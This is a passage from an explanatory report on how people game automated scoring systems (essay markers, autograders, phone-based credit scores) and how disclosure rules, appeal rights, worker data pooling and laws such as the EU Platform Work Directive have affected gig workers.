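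The measure would also miss some other tricks that work on essay scorers. Repeating a whole essay, for example, barely changes the average similarity of its words. Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, recommend testing a scorer against likely tricks before launch. They tried longer answers, words copied from the question and general academic vocabulary on three open-source programs that mark short answers. Cahill and colleagues report that some of the programs were much easier to fool than others, and that it wasn't possible to tell from their design alone which would be weakest.

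### Adding a human marker

On important tests such as the GRE, ETS sends an essay to additional human markers when e-rater and the first human disagree widely, and usually discards e-rater's mark. This protects the score from tricks that are obvious to a reader, such as BABEL's nonsensical sentences. It works less well against memorised templates, which markers often fail to recognise.

Pearson has tried to combine human and automated marking. Hughes and Clesham (2024), in *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, explain that since 2022 software has given essays and some spoken answers in the Pearson Test of English a "gaming score" from 0 to 1. The score depends on how closely an answer resembles known templates, how much original content it has and how coherent it is. An answer with a gaming score above a set threshold gets no marks.

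Pearson compared the software with pairs of human markers who couldn't see the gaming score.

| | Written answers | Spoken answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Answers on which both humans agreed | 1,530 | 823 |
| Answers flagged by software but cleared by both humans | 16 | 0 |

Hughes and Clesham divide 16 by 1,530 to get a false-positive rate of about 1% for writing. But the 1,530 include answers that both humans considered gamed, which can't be false positives. If half of the 1,530 were gamed, the rate among honest answers would be about 2%. The calculation also leaves out the 470 answers on which the humans disagreed, which were probably the hardest to judge. Pearson then reviewed the 16 cases, found a lot of template text in all of them and concluded that the software had been right. That may be true, but a fair review would also have rechecked answers that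 the software had cleared.

Because people disagreed about so many answers, Pearson set the software to act only on clear cases. In 2024 it added human markers for the content of two speaking tasks, describing an image and retelling a lecture. The markers see whether the software found significant, some, or little to no evidence of gaming. If a marker's content score differs at all from the software's, a senior marker decides. Markers can judge whether the test taker has said anything original, after the software has checked the answer for templates it recognises from thousands of others.

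In a trial with 998 test takers, speaking scores with and without the added human marking correlated at 0.95. This is weak evidence about gaming, because the correlation would be 1 even if human marking lowered everyone's score by five points. The markers also couldn't see the software's evidence, so Pearson hadn't yet tested the full process.

Human marking may also discourage test takers from trying to game the test, an effect that these figures don't measure. Some coaches tell test takers that the software gives higher scores for a British accent, robotic speech or constant talking. Others advise giving only part of an answer to avoid mistakes. Test takers may be less willing to follow such advice if they know that a person will also listen. Hughes and Clesham call the earlier software changes effective, but give no figures for gaming or English ability before and after them. In Pearson's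 other study, each update to the detector helped only temporarily.

### Limiting guesses in programming courses

A teacher who uses an autograder can discourage guessing by limiting the number of submissions, delaying the results or taking off marks for each attempt. A student might be able to make 40 guesses in the 20 minutes that careful testing would take. If each result took ten minutes to arrive, the student could make only two guesses in that time, and careful testing would become the better choice.

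Each of the three methods affects some students more than others. A delay hurts students with jobs who can work only on the last evening much more than those who start early. A limit of five attempts stops endless guessing but may also stop a weak student who learns something from each failure. A penalty gives students a reason to test their own code first, though nervous students may lose more marks than confident ones. Taking off marks only when a new version fails a test that the old one passed would spare students who make slow but steady progress.

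Fewer submissions would show that students guess less, but wouldn't show whether they learn more. A student who runs out of attempts may test more carefully, give up or copy from a friend. To tell these apart, a teacher could set different submission rules in two similar classes, then ask both classes to find bugs in unfamiliar code without an autograder.

### A scoring rule that expects people to game it

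In Kenya, lenders offer small loans through phone apps that score people partly on how they use their phones. One fraudster spent several months studying a lender's decisions with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested a scoring rule that accounts for such behaviour in advance. They recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi and built an app that paid them according to how they used their phones.

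In their model, extra effort gets harder the further a person moves from normal behaviour. If a scorer rewards phone calls, a person will make:

x = x₀ + β / c

Here x₀ is the number of calls the person would make anyway, β is the reward per call, and c is how quickly the effort grows with each extra call. With a reward of 2 cents, a person with c = 0.5 makes four extra calls, and one with c = 0.25 makes eight.

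If everyone made the same number of extra calls, the scorer could simply subtract them. The damage comes from differences between people. Suppose the right payment equals a person's natural number of calls, on a scale where natural calls and ease of gaming vary equally and independently, each with a variance of 1. Once the scorer has allowed for the averages, the mean squared error is:

(1 − β)² + β⁴

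The first part is the error from giving real differences too little weight, and the second is the error from differences in gaming. An ordinary rule, trained before anyone games it, sets β at 1 and has an error of 1 once people game it. The best rule sets β at about 0.59 and has an error of 0.29. If nobody gamed it, this rule would do worse than the ordinary one, with an error of 0.17 instead of zero.

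To build such a rule, Björkegren and colleagues first had to find out which behaviours were easy to fake. They paid randomly chosen people to change one behaviour at a time, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing messages easier than incoming ones. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation about twice as easy as those at the 10th.

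The app then offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted, for example, that they had a high income. An ordinary rule for predicting income took off 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.625 cents for each call made. The manipulation-resistant rule took off only 0.107 cents per text sent, plus another 0.121 cents for evening texts, and added 0.542 cents per call. Some people saw the formula and a calculator, while others learned only what the app was predicting. In an appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain that they wrote the formulas in words, such as 1 shilling off for every ten texts, because people in focus groups had trouble with decimals.

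The table gives the typical error in payments across all the characteristics the app tried to guess, with large errors counting more heavily.

| | Ordinary rule | Resistant rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward offered, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward offered, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When the formula was disclosed, the resistant rule's error was 11% lower than the ordinary rule's (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 5% and could easily be due to chance. Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%, but switching from a secret ordinary rule to a disclosed resistant one raised error by only 9.3%. Scorers may therefore be able to explain their rules without losing as much accuracy as they fear.

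People who couldn't see the formula often guessed wrong about what it rewarded. About 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the wrong direction, compared with about 26% when the formula was visible. Most of the individual estimates were too uncertain to rely on, but the pattern fits other evidence that people can waste effort when they act on their own theories of how a system works.

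The experiment used real money and random assignment, so it provides stronger evidence than the earlier simulations of gaming. But its rules predicted participants' characteristics poorly. Even before anyone had a reason to game the app, phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income. Participants got a new challenge each week, so the results don't show what would happen if people had months to study one rule.

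Companies more often respond to gaming by retraining their software on new data. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) compares the two approaches in a simulation. The ordinary rule's squared error rose from 0.27 to 3,961 once people adapted their behavior to it, then fell to 626 after one retraining, 8.4 after two and 4.4 after three. The resistant rule had an error of 1.9 from the start. When it was built on badly wrong estimates of what was easy to fake, its error was 10.8, and two rounds of retraining reduced that to 2.5. A lender could therefore start with a rough resistant rule and retrain it later, avoiding the very large errors the ordinary rule made before its second retraining.

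The rough estimates might be fairly easy to get. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond to rewards, and their answers had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured difficulty of manipulation. In simulations, a rule based on these guesses predicted income much better than an ordinary rule did, and predicted intelligence about as well. Leaving out everything that is easy to fake would be simpler, but would lose useful information.

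### Where fixes failed or moved the problem

A detector looks for signs of a tactic, so people can evade it by changing the tactic, as test takers did when Pearson updated its software. The Kenyan rule instead resisted gaming by reducing the reward for anything easy to change, which didn't require identifying who was cheating. Google did something similar when it began to discount bad links instead of demoting the sites they pointed to. People can still look for another way to raise their score, but they gain less from the old one, and honest people are less likely to be wrongly penalized.

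Neither approach gives people a reason to improve, so a student who no longer gains from padding may stop trying. Removing star ratings can make pay fairer without making a plumber more skilled. The Uber experiment is unusual because it gave drivers information they could use to do the job better.

A change can also appear to have reduced gaming when it has only moved the gaming somewhere that nobody measures. Shoppers benefit less from fewer spam sites in Google's product results if the same sellers have put their links on Reddit. If a smaller share of answers in an English test is flagged, people may have stopped using templates or may have found new ones.

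A change can also look less successful after more time has passed. Airbnb could count the extra reviews from its coupon within weeks, but needed a year of bookings and later guests' experiences to find that the reviews hadn't helped. Fradkin suggests that companies reanalyze old experiments with the data they have collected since. This would cost much less than a new experiment and might show which apparent successes lasted.

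## What disclosure, appeal rights, worker organising and law have achieved

Companies usually change a scoring system only when it suits them, so workers and governments have tried to force changes from outside. The cable technicians who asked for a 9 because of a rumoured glitch needed an explanation of how the ratings worked. The driver who lost access after one passenger's complaint needed a quick way to appeal. A freelancer whose score falls can't tell whether their own work or a new algorithm is the cause, but a group of freelancers who pool their records might find out, and can also bargain. A law can set minimum standards that platforms have to meet even if workers would accept less.

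### What the EU requires of platforms

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, uses all of these approaches. By a worker's first working day, a platform must tell them which data its automated systems use, what the main parameters are and how much each one matters, though it doesn't have to publish the whole formula. It must also explain the grounds for closing an account or refusing payment, and give workers updated information before any change that affects their working conditions.

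Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account. The staff who oversee the software must have the authority to overrule it, and the platform can't dismiss them for doing so. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. That is still a long wait for someone who lives on daily fares, since two weeks without work costs about 4% of a year's income.

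Workers' representatives can get figures on how many people work through the platform and, on request, their average hours and income. Workers must also have a private way to contact each other. When the facts suggest that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Employees can claim a minimum wage and sick pay, which protect them from some of the harm a bad score can do.

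The rights to an explanation and a review exclude people who count as business users under a separate EU regulation, which has its own rules on ranking and complaints (Wang, 2026, *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*). A freelancer may therefore have to establish their legal status before they know which complaint to make.

### Four countries met the deadline

EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to the EUobserver report *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). Haász (2026) cites the same count and names the four that met it as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. A day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia. Some other countries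 have parts of the law in place. Malta and Cyprus, for example, already give platform workers employment status.

There is therefore almost no evidence yet of what the directive has achieved, and the European Commission's review isn't due until December 2029. For now, a platform that operates in both Estonia and Germany has to follow the new rules in only one of them, so researchers could compare how often it closes accounts in each country and how often it reverses those decisions.

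Spain's experience suggests that passing a law may not be enough to change how companies behave. In 2021 it passed the Rider Law, which strengthened food couriers' employment status and set rules on algorithmic transparency. Some companies changed how they employed people, but the largest, Glovo, kept using self-employed riders, according to EUobserver. Researchers writing in Social Europe found that one company's changes had done little to alter its control over workers. A year after the law took effect, that company had received no penalty, although labour inspectors and its own middle managers knew about the problems. Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from Glovo in contributions and fines.

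### What drivers found in their data

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people in the EU can ask a company for the data it holds about them. The Dutch regulator fined Uber €10 million, partly because it made these requests unnecessarily complicated for drivers. Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations* reports that the app had a request form that wasn't easy to reach or read.

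Some drivers went to court to get information that most workers can only guess at. WageIndicator's *April 2023* lists what Uber drivers asked about, including how the company matched them with passengers, set prices in advance and worked out average ratings. Drivers for a rival, Ola, asked about its "fraud probability score" for each driver. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that trade secrets didn't justify withholding information needed to explain an algorithm's decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Six months later a court found that Uber still hadn't complied and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply.

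Pooling drivers' data can reveal things that no driver could see alone. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 1.5 million trips, which 258 British Uber drivers had obtained through data requests. It compared the years before and after early 2023, when Uber stopped taking a fixed 25% of each fare and began to set the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately.

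Allowing for inflation, drivers' average pay fell from £22.20 to £19.06 for each hour they were logged in and available. Uber prefers to count only the time spent driving to passengers or carrying them, and by that measure pay fell from £37.01 to £35.91. Dividing the first measure by the second gives a rough estimate of how much of their available time drivers spent on jobs:

before: 22.20 / 37.01 ≈ 60%

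after: 19.06 / 35.91 ≈ 53%

Most of the fall therefore seems to have come from longer waits between jobs rather than lower pay while driving. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recruited too many people, and that their waiting time cost the company nothing.

The data also helped settle an argument about Uber's share of fares. Uber was right that its average cut per trip was still 25%, but it took a larger percentage of expensive trips. If it takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £30 fare, for example, the average of the two percentages is 25%, but Uber keeps £13 of the £40, or 32.5%. What Uber kept for each hour of driving, before its other costs, rose from £8.47 in 2020–2022 to £11.70 in 2023–2024. Around the end of 2024, Uber began to show drivers its average cut for the week, but they would need the figure for each trip to see this pattern.

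Binns and colleagues do not blame the whole fall in pay on the new pricing, because demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed too. The drivers they studied had signed up with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers get their data, so they may have had more problems with Uber than most drivers.

Revealing the fall in pay didn't reverse it. In September 2026 Worker Info Exchange's international arm filed a collective action in Amsterdam on behalf of Uber drivers in seven countries. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports the group's claim that affected UK drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. Binns and colleagues measured a fall of £3.14 an hour, which would add up to about that much for a driver who spent 32 hours a week on the app. The size of the claimed loss is therefore plausible, but the claim covers a longer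 period than the study's comparison and comes from one side of a lawsuit.

### Getting a closed account back

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber almost €825 million for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts in Europe between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator, explains that software, without human involvement, had suspended some drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed others for low ratings.

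Uber is appealing the fine. It denies that it ever automated permanent removals and says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). If that is right, ratings very rarely ended a driver's work for Uber, although the fear of removal could have influenced many more people. Uber told the Associated Press that it had dropped the policies years ago and now has human reviews and appeals (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). The fine came six years after the complaint and doesn't compensate the drivers, who would need to bring a separate claim.

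Having a person in the process doesn't guarantee a real review. In its 2023 ruling, the Amsterdam court found that Uber's human reviews were only symbolic. A platform could satisfy a badly written law by paying someone to approve every decision the software makes. To find out whether reviews work, a regulator could have independent reviewers recheck a random sample of closed accounts and count the mistakes the platform's own staff missed.

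Wrongful account closures may be common. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers, or roughly one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared. People who have lost an account may be more willing to answer such a survey, so the rate of wrongful closures among all workers could be lower. It could also be higher, because some workers who weren't cleared may have been innocent.

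Since January 2025, Seattle has required app companies to give most workers 14 days' notice before deactivating them, and to have a human review the decision. Companies also can't deactivate someone solely because of their average customer rating. Uber and Instacart challenged the law, but a federal appeals court declined to block it in 2025. The law could mainly affect drivers who never lose their accounts, because if they believe that a low average won't end their work, they have less reason to cancel trips or offer refunds to avoid a bad rating. Comparing them with drivers in a similar city without such a law could test this.

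### Fines for late deliveries in China

In 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* reported that food delivery platforms had repeatedly shortened the time they allowed for each order. Riders ran red lights and rode against traffic to avoid fines for lateness. When they delivered faster, the software used their times to shorten the limits further, including for other riders.

In July 2021 seven government agencies told platforms not to use "the strictest algorithm" to judge riders, and to set more moderate targets and relax delivery times. Rules that took effect in March 2022 required companies to protect workers' pay and rest when using algorithms to assign work. Meituan, the largest platform, published an outline of how it calculates delivery times. It said it made four estimates for each order and gave the rider the longest. It later tested points instead of fines for lateness, and said it would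 stop fining riders by the end of 2025.

These changes address the cause of the problem more directly than an appeal would, because they reduce the reward for dangerous riding, but they may not eliminate that reward. Suppose a rider earns 5 yuan per order and can deliver four orders an hour safely or five by running red lights. The rider earns an extra 5 yuan an hour by taking the risk, even if nobody is fined for being late. Points can also matter as much as money if they determine who gets the best orders. Comparing accident records from cities where Meituan ended fines earlier with those from cities where it ended them later would provide much better evidence than its announcements, especially if the records came from hospitals or the police.

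### When workers act together

Clients on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, can reject finished work and keep it without paying. Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built Turkopticon, a tool that reverses the usual rating system by letting workers rate clients and see other workers' ratings before accepting a task.

*Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov, 2020) tested the value of Turkopticon's client ratings. Working for well-rated clients paid about 40% more per hour than working for badly rated ones, because the tasks took less time and the clients rejected less work. The researchers also posted tasks under accounts with different reputations, and workers took the tasks from well-rated accounts faster. The ratings therefore helped workers find better clients and gave clients a reason to treat workers fairly. But this doesn't show that average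 pay on Mechanical Turk rose, because a worker who avoids a bad client may leave the task for someone who doesn't use Turkopticon.

Other workers have tried to change what the software offers. In the United States, a Facebook group called #DeclineNow urged DoorDash couriers to refuse any delivery that paid less than $7, to make the company offer more. This could work if enough couriers in one area took part, since DoorDash can't leave food undelivered. But a courier who accepts a $5 order still benefits from the others' refusals and loses no work. The evidence that the campaign raised pay is anecdotal.

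In the British Uber data, drivers whose hourly pay held up after the pricing change tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered, so the data don't show that refusing more trips helps individual drivers. The difference was small, and it may only mean that drivers with better offers had less reason to refuse them. Some drivers also feared that refusing trips would lead to less work later. One who had turned down two jobs wondered, "Is the system trying to ignore me?"

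That fear is sometimes justified. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. An algorithm that treats strikers the same as unreliable workers can penalise collective action even if nobody planned it.

Workers can also use data they collect to support a campaign for new laws. *FairFare* (2025) describes a tool that gathered records of 76,625 rides from 45 American drivers. Passengers paid $24.71 on average, and drivers received $13.60 before tips, or about 55%. The rest includes fees, so it isn't all profit for the platform. Labour organisers in Colorado told the researchers that the tool had helped them win a 2024 state law requiring more disclosure, though the researchers didn't measure its influence themselves.

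### Telling applicants about hiring software

Job applicants can't easily pool data, because most deal with an employer only once. Some laws therefore require employers to tell applicants about their software. Since July 2023 New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers automated tools that play a large part in hiring decisions. Employers must publish the results of a yearly check for racial and gender bias. They must also notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it will assess.

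This last requirement is important because people who learn only that an AI will assess them tend to present themselves as more analytical, whatever it measures. A notice that named the relevant qualities could correct mistaken guesses, but it would also tell applicants which qualities to exaggerate.

Very few employers seem to give such notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search 391 employers' websites as an applicant would. The students found 18 bias audits and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, since employers decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part in decisions to be covered, and don't have to publish a decision that it doesn't. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

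Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State comptroller reported that city officials had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Almost no applicant can have adapted to notices that employers didn't publish, so New York's experience provides little evidence about whether giving notice leads applicants to game the system.

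### How much of the rule to disclose

Platforms argue that if workers know exactly how a score works, dishonest ones will use the information to cheat. EU law partly reflects this concern. Wang explains that the EU's regulation on online platforms requires platforms to disclose their main ranking parameters, but allows them to withhold details that would let people game the results. Workers' groups answer that secrecy leaves honest people guessing and doesn't stop determined cheats from learning the rule.

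In the Kenyan phone-app experiment, disclosing an ordinary scoring rule made it less accurate, but people who couldn't see the rule often guessed wrong about what it rewarded. Secrecy may therefore protect a score's accuracy partly because people waste effort on things the score doesn't reward.

Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear what the platform would disclose, and to whom. Suppose Uber suspends drivers who take routes at least 30% longer than necessary on three trips. If it published that threshold, a dishonest driver could take detours of 29%. But if it told a suspended driver which three trips looked suspicious, the driver could explain that a bridge had been closed, and other drivers would learn almost nothing about how to cheat. The Amsterdam court made a similar judgement when it rejected the argument that disclosing information about fraud allegations would undermine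 the platforms' security, as Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* describes. (Despite the title, the ruling it describes was about data.)

The case for publishing the general rule is stronger when the rule rewards what customers want. A driver who learns that sudden braking lowers their score can raise it only by braking more gently, which is what passengers want. Disclosure is riskier when the measure is easy to fake, and it can be dangerous when people can raise their score by harming others, as delivery riders did when they ran red lights.

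A published rule is also useful only while it stays in force. Statistical models that Binns and colleagues trained on Uber trips from before 2023 failed badly at predicting drivers' pay in 2023. Models trained on data from after the change worked well, so experienced drivers could probably learn the new pattern in time. Warning drivers before a change, as the EU directive now requires, would spare them some relearning.

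Disclosure does less for workers who lose visibility gradually. A driver whose account is closed knows what to appeal against, but a freelancer who slips from the first page of search results to the fourth over several months may not notice. A fall in bookings could also mean that fewer clients are looking or that competitors have improved. Wang suggests that platforms keep dated records of changes in a worker's eligibility and ranking, and of the work available at the time. A reviewer could then check whether bookings fell because the ranking changed or because there was less work, without assuming that the platform had done something wrong.
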